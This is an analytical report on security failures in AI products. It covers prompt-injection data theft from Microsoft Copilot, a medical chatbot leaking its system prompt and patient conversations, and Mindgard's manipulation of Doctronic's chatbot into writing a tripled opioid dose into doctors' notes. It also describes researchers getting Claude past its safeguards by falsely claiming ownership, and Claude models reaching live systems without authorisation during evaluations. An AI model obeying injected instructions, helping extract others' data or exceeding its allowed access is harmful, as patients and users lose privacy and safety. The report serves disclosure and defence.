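A hospital deciding which of these flaws to worry about would do better to read the individual answers on the scoring form than the total score. The answers show whether a stranger's email is enough for the attack or a member of staff also has to click something, which affects what the hospital can do about it. The total score doesn't show that difference, and it also varies with who filled in the form.

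### Whether the fixes are working

This series can be read as a sign that Microsoft keeps closing individual attack routes without fixing their cause or, more optimistically, that outside research is working, since researchers keep finding flaws before criminals do.

Nobody is known to have used any of the four attack chains against a real victim. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft reported no known exploitation of EchoLeak against customers, and Malwarebytes' *“Reprompt” attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026) found no evidence that Reprompt had been exploited. Microsoft's records list SearchLeak and CoSnitch as not exploited. Varonis also saw no use of CoSnitch, but it can't read Microsoft's logs, so Microsoft's statement carries more weight. Even Microsoft might have trouble detecting this kind of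 theft, because it looks much like a user asking Copilot to search their email or summarise a web page. Microsoft's records don't describe how the company looked for misuse.

Microsoft also repaired EchoLeak, SearchLeak and CoSnitch on its own servers, so customers had no updates to install. It has said very little publicly about its defences, however. For SearchLeak and CoSnitch, it said only that the flaw is "fully mitigated" and that the CVE exists for transparency. Most of what outsiders know about the classifier, the link filter, the safeguard on outgoing requests and the cleaning of answers comes from people describing how to get past them.

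In all four attacks, Copilot met Simon Willison's three conditions for data theft through an AI product, which Brodt and colleagues cite: it read text from untrusted sources, had access to private data, and could communicate with the outside world. Writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that the model's failure to separate instructions from data may never have a complete fix. Other companies' products have the same problem. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, in which an email with hidden instructions made ChatGPT's research agent take data from a connected Gmail account. OpenAI fixed that vulnerability within about two months.

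It would be unfair to blame Microsoft for not solving a problem that no company has solved, but its ordinary mistakes are harder to excuse. EchoLeak sent data out through a trusted Microsoft service that fetched outside addresses. Microsoft fixed it in May 2025, but about a year later SearchLeak sent data out through another such service. Varonis reported in August 2025 that the consumer Copilot obeyed instructions in a link, and later found, to its surprise, that the enterprise search page did too. Microsoft could have checked its products for both mistakes without any progress in AI research, but it either didn't check or missed them.

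Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, before Microsoft had finished fixing Reprompt. CoSnitch was therefore not a way around that fix, although it was the last of the four to appear, and it is weaker evidence for the pessimist than its date suggests. Still, the January fix left a closely related route open for another seven months, even though Microsoft already knew about that route.

The time to a fix hasn't improved, either. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, about five for Reprompt and eight for CoSnitch, though three cases in two products are too few to establish a trend. A long delay matters more if other people can find the same flaw. Microsoft's record for CoSnitch separately credits a researcher at Varonis, a Microsoft employee and someone with no listed employer. It's unclear from the record whether they worked independently, but if they did, a criminal could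 have found the flaw too.

The first attack needed no click and the three later ones did, probably because Varonis found all three while studying links, not because Copilot had become safer. Brodt and colleagues list a zero-click attack on Google's enterprise assistant from December 2025, so that kind of flaw still existed elsewhere.

On balance, the pessimist better explains why the flaws recur, although outside testing has clearly helped. Without it, Microsoft might not have learned of these routes until someone used them. The confirmed flaws are real, but both companies that did the testing have products to sell. Aim Labs used its EchoLeak page to promote software that guards against similar attacks, and Varonis ended its accounts with offers of a demonstration. A better sign of progress than another fixed CVE would be a new chain that fails because Microsoft had already repaired the same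 weakness in a neighbouring product. Outsiders can check for that by retesting each link separately, in both Copilots and with enough trials to give a reliable result, instead of just confirming that the published attack no longer works.

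## A patient chatbot examined with a web browser

Madrid-García and Rujas found a patient chatbot that leaked private conversations because its servers returned them to anyone who sent the right request. Unlike the Copilot attacks, the leak did not depend on getting a model to follow a stranger's instructions. The chatbot answered medical questions from a small set of educational documents and was open to the public without an account. Its developers had built it on a widely used open-source framework for retrieval-augmented generation. Madrid-García and Rujas had no outside funding and declare no conflicts of interest.

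### Exploring with a model, checking by hand

In the first stage, Madrid-García and Rujas connected Claude Opus 4.6 to a web browser and asked it to find out whether the chatbot would reveal its system prompt. Claude questioned the live chatbot directly, trying eight approaches that ranged from a plain question to requests presented as translation or creative writing. The researchers then asked Claude to examine what the web page exposed, write a report, collect the chatbot's documents and past conversations, and build a program to extract everything it had found.

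The researchers treated the results of the first stage only as leads. In the second stage, they used Chrome's developer tools to read for themselves the messages the page sent while they typed a question, when they submitted it, and during and after the answer. They also sent their own requests to addresses they found there. They counted a finding only if they could reproduce it by hand and understand it without relying on Claude's explanation.

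That rule is good because a model looking for leaks can describe a plausible server that doesn't exist. It protects against such false findings, but the study may still have missed real flaws, so it can't establish that the chatbot had no others.

### Instructions in the visitor's own traffic

The chatbot generally deflected requests for its instructions. But whenever a visitor asked a question, the page's traffic included the complete system prompt and the chatbot's document search settings.

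A chatbot of this kind splits each document into short passages, called chunks, and uses an embedding model to turn each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts each question the same way and looks for the chunks with the most similar numbers. In this chatbot, any visitor could read how long the chunks were, how similar a chunk had to be to the question, and which embedding model did the conversion. The traffic also showed the language model in use, six others on standby, and the internal address of the database, with an empty field for the access key. The server separately provided a machine-readable description of 25 addresses that accepted requests.

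Visitors control their own browsers, so a vendor has to assume they can read everything the browser receives. Madrid-García and Rujas blame a misplaced trust boundary between the browser and the server. The system prompt and settings should have stayed on the server, which could have added them to each question after it arrived.

The page included the prompt in its request to the server. If the server used that copy instead of its own, a visitor could also have rewritten the chatbot's instructions. Madrid-García and Rujas don't report testing this, although a tester could have done so without touching anyone else's data. Kaya and colleagues found a similar weakness in website plugins that accepted the browser's copy of the conversation without checking it.

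The system prompt was short and generic, so reading it would have harmed nobody. The surrounding traffic was more useful to an attacker because it showed where to find the documents and conversations.

### Why a test of answers would have passed it

In conversation, the patient chatbot protected its instructions better than most products do, and somebody who tested only its answers would probably have been impressed. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) found that more than 80% of the applications it measured leaked system prompt content in conversation. About half of the applications that leaked had instructions forbidding it.

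A medical evaluator would next check accuracy. The patient chatbot might have done well on that too, since its answers came from curated material. Madrid-García and Rujas cite a review of studies of language models in health care in which about 95% of the evaluations focused on accuracy, and they say that published assessments mostly leave out the security of the surrounding software.

| What leaked | What a test of answers would probably show | What would have prevented the leak |
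|---|---|---|
| System prompt and search settings | The chatbot declines to reveal its instructions | Keeping both on the server |
| Eight source documents | Answers that fit the approved material | Requiring a login for administrative addresses |
| Recent patient conversations | Nothing unusual | Not storing them, or restricting who can retrieve them |

None of the measures in the last column involves the model. A better system prompt or a more cautious model would not have fixed any of the three leaks.

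In *Privacy Challenges and Solutions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Enhanced LLMs for Healthcare Chatbots*, Guan, Kwok and colleagues (2025) divide these products into three stages: storing data, transmitting it, and retrieving it to generate an answer. They consider the last stage the easiest for an outside attacker to reach, because users type their questions there. In this chatbot, the storage was about as easy to reach. An evaluation that covers only the last stage can miss serious leaks in the other two.

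Larger products have failed in the same way, and researchers found the exposed data without needing to mislead a model. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, a researcher called Harry found 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A setting in the app's storage service let anyone register as an authenticated user and read the data. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) describes an open storage bucket belonging to 302.ai that held more than 144,000 AI chat logs.

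*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) treats a prompt that leaks through conversation and a configuration file that leaks through a web server as the same basic failure. That fairly describes the result, but the two leaks need different fixes, and a vendor that has fixed one may still have the other.

### The privacy claim and the stored conversations

The eight source documents included patient-education material and scientific articles. The server returned each one in numbered chunks, so anyone could reassemble the full text. The harm was probably small because much of the material was meant for the public. Madrid-García and Rujas point out that the same fault in another product could expose clinical notes or documents written by patients.

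Access to the conversations was much more serious. A single request returned up to 1,000 of the most recent exchanges, each with the patient's question, the chatbot's answer, the time and a subject keyword. They came from patients and caregivers, in several languages, and went back several months. The limit applied to each request, so the store may have held more. Someone who repeated the request regularly could also have collected new conversations as they arrived.

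Madrid-García and Rujas report that the records contained no direct identifiers. That gives patients some protection, but people put revealing details into their questions, and a rare diagnosis and a town may be enough for a neighbour to recognise someone. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, analysed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 people in four countries. They found personal health data in 21.31% and a high or extreme privacy risk in 3.62%, from details such as stigmatised conditions, direct identifiers and precise locations. A medical chatbot would presumably attract a larger share of health questions than a general one like ChatGPT.

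The stored conversations contradicted the claim in the chatbot's published description that it kept no chat histories. An outsider can sometimes disprove such a claim by finding a single stored conversation, but can never confirm it, because conversations may be stored where outsiders can't see them. The most useful privacy claims to check are therefore those that a single observation could contradict.

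The system prompt also did not match its published description, which presented it as purpose-built, designed around patients and validated by AI specialists. The prompt in the traffic had none of the patient-centred or safety instructions that this implied. This evidence is a little weaker because "validated" is vague and the developers might have replaced the prompt after writing the description.

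Neither mismatch proves that the developers lied. Madrid-García and Rujas warn that prototype frameworks and demonstration settings can become clinical risks in real use. If the framework saved conversations by default, the developers could have made the false claim honestly. Either way, patients may have asked the chatbot about symptoms or doubts they would have kept from a doctor, because they believed it kept no record.

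### How little would have confirmed the leak

Madrid-García and Rujas opened the stored conversations to verify what Claude had found. They did not analyse individual patients, published none of the text, kept only the minimum needed to document the exposure, and sent requests no faster than an ordinary user would. They add in their ethics statement that they did not recruit human participants or interact with them directly. But the patients had not agreed to let the researchers see their questions, and careful handling afterwards doesn't show whether the researchers needed to open the records.

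Published disclosure rules set a stricter standard. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters*, a set of model rules for organisations that invite reports, requires researchers to stop once they have confirmed a flaw or encountered sensitive data. They should use test accounts and must not read other people's communications unless proving the flaw requires it. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with agencies in Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, similarly advises suppliers to limit researchers to the minimum exploitation needed to confirm a flaw. These rules bind people who test under a policy that adopts them. Nothing suggests that the chatbot had such a policy, but the rules are still a reasonable benchmark.

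By that standard, the researchers could have stopped earlier. Their own traffic already contained strong evidence that the privacy claim was false. The suggestion feature showed them earlier users' questions, so the system must have kept those somewhere. The page also tried to save their question and its answer to a conversation store. At that point they could have reported the storage without requesting any records.

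The researchers would still have had to show that a stranger could read the stored conversations. The least intrusive way would have been to ask the chatbot something harmless that nobody else would write, request the most recent records, and search them for that sentence. If the reply also included other people's conversations, the researchers could have discarded it without reading the rest and left the developers to measure the exposure from their own records. The researchers would have learned less about how many months and languages the records covered, but their report to the developers would have been just as convincing.

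Some of the instructions to Claude are harder to defend. Madrid-García and Rujas asked for code to extract the leaked conversations, then for a final program to retrieve every stored record. They don't report how many conversations they downloaded or when they deleted them. If Claude read any of the conversations, the text would also have passed through Anthropic's servers, where the model runs. That would be hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that they disclosed nothing to third parties.

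Other researchers have collected much more data. Harry, for example, extracted and analysed a million Chat & Ask AI messages from 60,000 users. A sample that size can show what people tell a chatbot, but confirming the leak required only a tiny fraction of it.

### The cost of leaving out the name

After Madrid-García and Rujas reported their findings privately in April 2026, the application went offline for corrective work. Their paper, which appeared within about a month, leaves out the names of the chatbot, its developer, the disease it covers and the publication that describes it. They give three reasons: to reduce the risk of misuse, to avoid needlessly damaging patients' trust in digital health tools, and to focus on lessons for other products.

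The risk of misuse became a weaker reason not to name the product once the application was down, although the developers might have brought it back with some flaws unfixed. CERT/CC's model rules allow a researcher to disclose a flaw after it is fixed and to describe the kind of data it exposed, but not the data itself. Madrid-García and Rujas could have waited for the fix and then named the product within those limits.

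The argument about trust is less persuasive. Patients who used this chatbot trusted a false statement about their data, and they can't tell from the paper that it concerns them. CISA's guidance advises suppliers against silent fixes, where they repair a flaw without telling customers. A paper that doesn't name the chatbot leaves patients in much the same position, unless the developers told them separately. The publication that describes the chatbot also remains uncorrected, so a clinic could still read it and believe the privacy claim.

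As with HiddenLayer's unnamed scribe, nobody else can retest the product, and the paper includes no statement from the developers. Readers have to rely on the researchers' account, which is fairly credible because it is detailed and its claims are restrained. Madrid-García and Rujas say that one deployment can't represent all chatbots of this type. Their case shows that a medical product can deflect questions about its instructions while leaking the information around them. Finding out how often this happens would take a survey of many products.

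The paper doesn't name the open-source framework either, and this may be the more serious omission. If the faults came from the framework's default settings, other clinics and patient groups could be running chatbots with the same leaks. The researchers report contacting the chatbot's developers but don't mention the framework's maintainers. A private report to the maintainers could have led to safer defaults without publicly identifying the chatbot.

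A regulator could also check what the public can't. Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution* describes a law that protects researchers who, among other conditions, promptly report a flaw to the system's owner, the data protection regulator and the national cybersecurity centre. Within ten days of the fix, they must also delete any data they collected. Under a similar arrangement, a researcher could leave the product unnamed in public while an authority with legal powers followed up on the patients' behalf.

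### An assistant that never refused

Madrid-García and Rujas told Claude that they had built the chatbot. They describe this claim as a deliberate test of whether the model's safeguards would allow a security request that seemed to come from a developer, and they stress that they deceived no third party. They expected Claude to refuse, or at least to ask whether they had permission, but it helped with every request, including those for patients' conversations.

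A safeguard of this kind exists to protect the people whose systems and data are at stake, here the developers and their patients, even though the researchers misled only a piece of software. The researchers also can't tell whether the false story made any difference, because they did not repeat their requests while saying truthfully that the chatbot belonged to someone else.

The study is also limited as evidence that anyone could have done this, because Rujas works at a telecommunications engineering school and the researchers did not ask a beginner to try. The manual checks used tools built into Chrome, and an experienced web developer would not have needed Claude to read the traffic. Claude would help a beginner mainly by suggesting where to look and writing the code. A beginner could probably have succeeded with that help, since Claude proposed the checks and carried out some of them.

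Outsiders are now more likely to examine a chatbot run by a small health charity or a university group. A chatbot with a few thousand users might once have escaped attention because nobody with the right skills would spend an afternoon on it. Now a curious patient with a consumer subscription can ask an AI model to do most of the examination.

AI companies have since tightened their controls. Anthropic released the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, in April 2026 with safeguards that automatically block requests suggesting prohibited or high-risk cybersecurity work. It later listed mass data exfiltration among the activities blocked by default. A request to extract every stored conversation might now fail, or it might pass if it looked like it came from a developer debugging their own product. Madrid-García and Rujas did not repeat their assessment with a newer model.

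By October 2026, researchers whose legitimate work Claude blocks could apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Individuals have to prove their identity with an official document and describe their security work. Approved researchers are interrupted less often during tasks such as confirming vulnerabilities, although Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block some permitted work. Identity checks make misuse riskier for the person doing it, but they don't establish who owns a particular chatbot, and the false statement in this case was about ownership.

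A model can also end up in a live system when nobody intends to deceive it. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers during security evaluations, because an outside company's test environment had an internet connection it should not have had. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, so the incidents provide little evidence about how those safeguards perform. They do suggest that a model's understanding of where it is working is a poor substitute for technical limits on what it can reach.

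Vendors can also use AI to test their own products. Madrid-García and Rujas recommend independent security reviews before launch and periodically afterwards, including AI-assisted tests. The chatbot's developers could have run this assessment themselves with a consumer subscription, and would not have needed to mislead the model about who they were.

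## Doctronic and Heidi Health: two clinical tools, two vendor responses

Mindgard, a London company that sells security testing for AI systems, tested two clinical products in early 2026 and named both publicly. Doctronic runs a medical chatbot for the public, and Heidi Health makes an AI scribe that doctors use in New Zealand's emergency departments. On the first day of testing each product, Mindgard got it to disclose its system prompt and then accept replacement instructions. Because Mindgard named Doctronic, the company and its government partner responded publicly. Readers can therefore weigh both sides, which they can't do for HiddenLayer's scribe or the patient chatbot.

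### False guidance in a doctor's briefing

Anyone can use Doctronic's chatbot for free, and a user who wants a human opinion can book a video visit with a licensed physician. The chatbot turns the conversation into a SOAP note, which the physician receives before the visit. Clinicians use this standard format to record the patient's complaint, the findings, an assessment and a plan.

Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* shows that false guidance could reach the physician this way. The testers got the chatbot to accept an invented guideline that tripled the standard dose of an opioid painkiller. When they then posed as a patient with back pain who wanted only the standard dose, the chatbot put the tripled dose in the plan section of its note.

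Doctors are used to patients asking for more opioids than they need, and most would be wary. Here the patient didn't seem to have asked for anything unusual, and the high dose looked like the software's recommendation. According to the system prompt, a doctor is available within 10 to 15 minutes of booking, so there may be little time to question the note.

Doctronic also encourages trust in these notes by claiming on its website that its treatment plans match those of clinicians 99.2% of the time. Its application to Utah, included in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), cites a study of 500 urgent-care visits for that figure. Doctronic's two chief executives are among the study's authors. The patients in the study were presumably not trying to mislead the software, so the figure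 doesn't show how reliable a note is when somebody has tampered with it.

The false dose also outlasted the conversation. Doctronic stores the note and adds it to the system prompt in the patient's later sessions as medical history. Mindgard opened a new chat without repeating the attack, and the false dose was already there. Deleting the original conversation does not delete the note. CoSnitch's altered memories lasted in a similar way in Microsoft's consumer Copilot.

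Doctronic failed to maintain the trust boundary between what a user types and what it treats as its own record. Once the chatbot rewrites the user's claim as a clinical note, the claim's source is hard to identify, both for the physician and for the model in the next session. Doctronic could label each statement in the note with its source and use ordinary software to check every dose against a drug database before sending the note. It could also keep old notes out of the system prompt and pass them to the model as patient data, though that would help less.

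Mindgard did not go through with a real consultation, so nobody knows whether a physician would have noticed the dose. Mindgard shows the false dose in the later session's instructions but doesn't report that the chatbot recommended it again. It also states that the method would work with any medication, which is plausible but extrapolates from a few examples.

### Who could be harmed

Some of Mindgard's most striking results have little to do with the note. The chatbot also repeated false claims about vaccines and gave instructions for making an illegal drug. Such output could do serious harm, mainly to the person who deceived the chatbot to get it, though Mindgard says it lacked the expertise to judge whether the drug instructions would work. Mindgard also says someone could prepare a conversation and leave it for another member of the household, but that person would have to continue the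 same chat.

The SOAP note is more worrying because its reader took no part in the conversation. The most likely attacker is a patient who wants a particular drug. Patients have always been able to lie to doctors, but now a product supplied by the doctor's own employer presents the lie as a recommendation in professional language.

An honest patient might cause the same problem by pasting in bad medical advice from a website. Mindgard doesn't report testing this, but it would be worth testing, since misinformed patients are far more common than patients who attack chatbots.

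### Whether the flaw reached Utah's pilot

Doctronic also takes part in a pilot in which Utah has relaxed some licensing rules so that an AI system can renew prescriptions. The agreement dates from October 2025, and the service was running when Mindgard began its tests in January. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* broke the story and linked the findings to the pilot, but reported that Mindgard had tested the public chatbot. The agreement covers only prescription renewals, not the chatbot or any other service on Doctronic's website.

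A renewal goes through several checks that the public chatbot doesn't need. The patient proves their identity through an outside company and uploads a photo of the medicine's label. Doctronic then looks up the current prescription through Surescripts, a network that carries prescription records between doctors and pharmacies. If the records show a newer prescription with a different dose, Doctronic sends the case to a physician. The AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent test results. It can renew only drugs on a fixed list, which originally had 192 drugs and no controlled substances, and it can't change a dose. For the first 250 patients, a physician licensed in Utah had to approve each renewal before it went to the pharmacy.

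Matt Pavelle, a co-chief executive of Doctronic, relied on these checks in his replies. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot*, he called the Utah system "structurally different" from the one Mindgard tested and said it would reject similar attempts. He argued that Mindgard had made a chatbot produce unsafe text in a single session, and that this text authorised no prescription and changed nothing for other users. He told Axios that a licensed physician reviews every prescription nationwide before authorising it, and that all Doctronic programmes exclude controlled substances, whatever a conversation or note contains.

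Utah's AI office told MedCity News that it had known about this kind of risk before the pilot began and had designed the safeguards with it in mind. It also called such independent testing valuable. In response to Pavelle, Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said his company had no way to tell whether Doctronic ran a separate version of the chatbot.

Garraghan concedes that Mindgard has no evidence that its attack worked on the renewal system. The most alarming result, the opioid dose, would face at least two barriers there. If the drug and dose come from prescription records and ordinary software enforces the list, getting the chatbot to say something different would not change the prescription.

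Pavelle's reply also has gaps. He is right that one user's session did not affect other users, but the effects can extend beyond "a single session" because Doctronic stores the note and feeds it into the same patient's next session. His appeal to physician review misses part of the problem, because the physician reads that note before deciding. Review is a strong safeguard against a bad decision by the AI, but a weaker one against false information that the AI has gathered and written up.

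In the Utah system, a renewal that the AI should have refused is probably a more realistic danger than a wrong dose. The drugs it can renew include blood thinners and heart medicines, and the decision depends partly on what the patient reports in the conversation. A patient could lie to a human doctor about side effects just as easily, but a doctor would not believe an invented rule that a drug no longer requires blood tests. The public chatbot accepted invented rules of that kind.

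Four questions would settle most of the dispute:

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the renewal system read notes from the public chatbot? | Doctronic's design documents, or a test account that already has a false note in its history |
| Can a conversation change the drug or the dose? | Attacks on a test copy, judged by the order that would go to the pharmacy and not by the chat |
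| Can a conversation turn a refusal into a renewal? | Fictional patients whom the AI should refuse, with and without false guidance, over many trials |
| Has anyone tried it on the live system? | The record of every decision, which Doctronic promised to keep in its application |

An outsider could not responsibly collect this evidence alone, because a tester would need a verified identity and a real prescription, and a successful test would mean ordering medicine under false pretences. Doctronic could provide a test copy, and Utah could ask for one. The decision records could show whether somebody had already attempted an attack, but finding no attempts would not prove that an attack would fail.

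### What Utah has published since

About three months into the pilot, Utah's AI office posted an update on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The office acknowledged the security report and concluded that the pilot's safeguards "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users". This is reassuring about ordinary patients, but Mindgard tested what happens when a user sets out to deceive the system. For such users, the office mentioned only the measures that stop the system from dispensing controlled substances.

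The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected more broadly. In a letter dated 20 April and signed by eleven of its fourteen members, the board complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and called for an immediate suspension. The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every renewal. It also said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch.

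The first results, published in May, cover five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97%. The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and physicians thought it had been too cautious in 31% of these.

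Those are decent figures for a system dealing with honest patients, though the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data. They are only weak evidence about Mindgard's concern. The reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so a patient who corrupted that information could have misled both the AI and the reviewer, and their matching decisions would have counted as agreement.

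Utah has since tightened the pilot. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the original agreement allowed the second phase, in which the AI can send renewals straight to a pharmacy, to begin after 250 prescriptions in total. Each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions of its own and the office's approval before entering that phase.

The office also removed two drugs from the list without explaining why: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache medicines. Butalbital can cause dependence, so its presence on the original list weakens Pavelle's argument to MedCity News that people had little reason to cheat the system because there was no large black market for statins.

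In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the limited evidence from before the launch and the lack of any plan for independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides officials prepared for the medical board, reports that an independent evaluation has begun and that a third party will check Doctronic's data. The slides don't make clear whether the evaluators will attack the system or only recheck its decisions. An evaluation of ordinary cases could confirm every figure above and still miss the flaw.

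The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that outside firms stress-test the safeguards in two newer pilots, in which AI systems treat acne and provide physical therapy. It does not say this about the prescription renewals.

Seven months after the pilot began, physicians were still approving every renewal. Doctronic's agreement ran until October 2026, and the state had to make a new decision to extend it. On 5 October, Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that Utah was expanding the wider programme. Four days later, Bruce (2026) still included Doctronic among the state's pilots in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*.

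### Heidi Health's scribe in New Zealand

The system prompt of Heidi's scribe forbids it from suggesting its own diagnoses, tests or treatments. New Zealand's public health service has introduced the scribe in emergency departments across the country, giving more than 1,250 frontline clinicians access. Mindgard reports that Health New Zealand's expert advisory group on AI reviewed the scribe's privacy and security before the rollout, in an approval process that took eight to ten months.

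Mindgard gave the scribe a fictional patient and asked for a diagnosis. The scribe declined, but after accepting replacement instructions, it offered a diagnosis for the same patient. Mindgard published only one such comparison, which shows that the restriction can fail but not how often.

The scribe refused to give a diagnosis before the attack, which helps explain how a long review could miss the problem. A reviewer who simply asked for a diagnosis would probably have seen it decline and moved on. Mindgard argues that such reviews examine compliance, safety documents and intended use, and that clinical and policy experts usually lack the skills to make a product misbehave on purpose. Mindgard sells that skill, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. It also infers the gap in the review from its own findings and doesn't describe what the advisory group tested. Still, the attack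 took three steps and no advanced technical expertise, so a review that seriously tried to make the scribe misbehave would very likely have found the problem.

Mindgard's suggestion that the advisory group should have had access to the system prompt is a good one. Reading it would have shown reviewers that the scribe avoided making diagnoses at least partly because of a written instruction, and might have led them to ask what would happen if the instruction failed. One possible safeguard is separate software that checks each note and flags any diagnosis the clinician did not mention during the consultation.

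Utah's reviewers also came mostly from medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now plans to have outside evaluators vet new proposals technically as well as clinically, which partly matches what Mindgard recommends for New Zealand.

The danger to patients is less direct than with Doctronic. The person who manipulates the scribe is a clinician with an account, who knows perfectly well that the diagnosis came from software. Mindgard's most believable scenario involves no malice. A tired doctor wants a quick second opinion, the patient's details are already in the scribe, and the hospital has approved it, so using it feels safer than opening ChatGPT. If the suggested diagnosis then went into the patient's record, later clinicians might not realise that a colleague hadn't reached it independently. (Whether a scribe that can do this counts as a medical device is a question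 for regulators.)

Mindgard doesn't report that a patient or an imported document could trigger the same behaviour, that the replacement instructions carried over into later sessions, or that any patient records leaked. It warns about exposure of patient data, but its example is general advice on how a dishonest doctor could misuse records they can already open.

Doctronic's objection could apply here too. Mindgard used accounts it had created for research, and its testing did not involve live clinical work. The scribe in an emergency department may have had different settings, so the finding strictly concerns Heidi's product, not the hospitals' installation of it.

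### Why one disclosure ended in a fix

Mindgard published a timeline for each case. Both record the vendor's messages only as Mindgard summarised them.

| Event in 2026 | Doctronic | Heidi Health |
|---|---|---|
| Mindgard finds the flaws | 9 January | 3 February |
| First contact | 23 January | 19 February |
| First reply from a person | 23 January: asks for more information | 19 February: declines unsolicited reports |
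| Mindgard sends the details | 23 January | 23 February |
| What the vendor does next | Passes the report to an internal team on 23 January; closes the support request automatically on 25 and 29 January | Asks technical questions and offers a test system on 23 February |
| Mindgard confirms a fix | No confirmation | 1 March |
| Publication | 3 March | 18 March |

Doctronic's first reply was friendlier than Heidi's. Axios mentions only Doctronic's automated message, but a Doctronic employee answered on the day of first contact, took the report and forwarded it. Heidi first told Mindgard that it did not engage with unsolicited vulnerability reports.

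Heidi's security team wrote to Mindgard later the same day to ask for the details, and asked again three days later because Mindgard had not sent them. Doctronic passed the report to an internal team that, as far as the timeline shows, never contacted Mindgard. Doctronic's support desk may have closed the request because it had forwarded the message, and engineers may have been working on the flaw, but Mindgard had nobody to ask.

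Mindgard warned both companies that it would publish. Heidi referred Mindgard to its compliance team, and its security team stepped in. Doctronic's support system closed the request again two days after the warning, apparently without anyone in authority having read it.

Mindgard could have done more to reach such a person. Its timeline has no entries for the 33 days between the second automatic closure and publication. In that time, it could have written to Doctronic's chief executives or to Utah's AI office. Axios did get an answer from Pavelle. Mindgard published 39 days after sending the details, whereas HiddenLayer's disclosure policy allows 45 days even when a vendor doesn't acknowledge a report.

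Heidi also let Mindgard check the fix. Heidi's security team agreed that the finding was relevant, said that its new guardrails blocked the attack, and gave Mindgard access to a staging system, a copy of the product used for testing. Mindgard could attack the copy without any risk to patients. Six days after sending Heidi the details, Mindgard confirmed that the reported problems were gone. Doctronic could have settled much of the argument about Utah by offering a copy of the renewal system for testing.

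Good communication may only partly explain Heidi's faster response. Heidi said its new guardrails worked on the day it received the details, so it had probably started building them earlier. Doctronic may also have had a harder problem to fix, because blocking one kind of manipulation in the chat would not remove false guidance from notes it had already stored.

Mindgard's confirmation covers only the attack it had reported, on the staging system. Mindgard doesn't say how many times it tried the attack, and a handful of failures would be weak evidence. It also doesn't say when the same guardrails reached the scribes in New Zealand's hospitals. Even so, Heidi's customers know more than Doctronic's do. Pavelle did not say in his statements to Axios and MedCity News whether Doctronic had changed its public chatbot, and Mindgard told Axios that the flaws were still there.

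Mindgard's choices about what to print are hard to defend. It published the wording that worked on Doctronic without a confirmed fix, yet blacked out most of the replacement instructions in its account of Heidi, which appeared after the fix.

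## What vendors accept, and where reports go

A researcher who finds a flaw in an AI product may have nowhere to report it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They found no policy or security contact for 96 of them (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws. Heidi Health's first reply to Mindgard, that it did not take unsolicited reports, was therefore less unusual than it may have seemed.

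### What the policies cover

Piao and colleagues took their vendors from nine product categories kept by Gartner, a research firm whose clients use its lists to choose technology. They looked for each vendor's reporting policy by checking bounty platforms, search engines, the vendor's own site and the standard file where websites can publish a security contact. They may have missed a few channels, but a researcher trying to report a flaw would probably miss those too. Of the vendors, 40% run a bug bounty programme, which pays for valid reports, and 16% accept reports without paying. Another 21 vendors offer only an email address or something similar.

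The policies of the 48 vendors that mention AI contained 422 relevant passages. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 of these, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). One of them then labelled the rest. The table shows how many times policies explicitly accepted or excluded some common types of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
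|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The percentages are based on very few policies. If one more vendor started accepting reports of hallucination, the last figure would double. (The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucination, apparently from dividing the one acceptance by the six exclusions instead of by all seven mentions.) Ten of the 264 vendors, fewer than 4%, accept reports of prompt injection.

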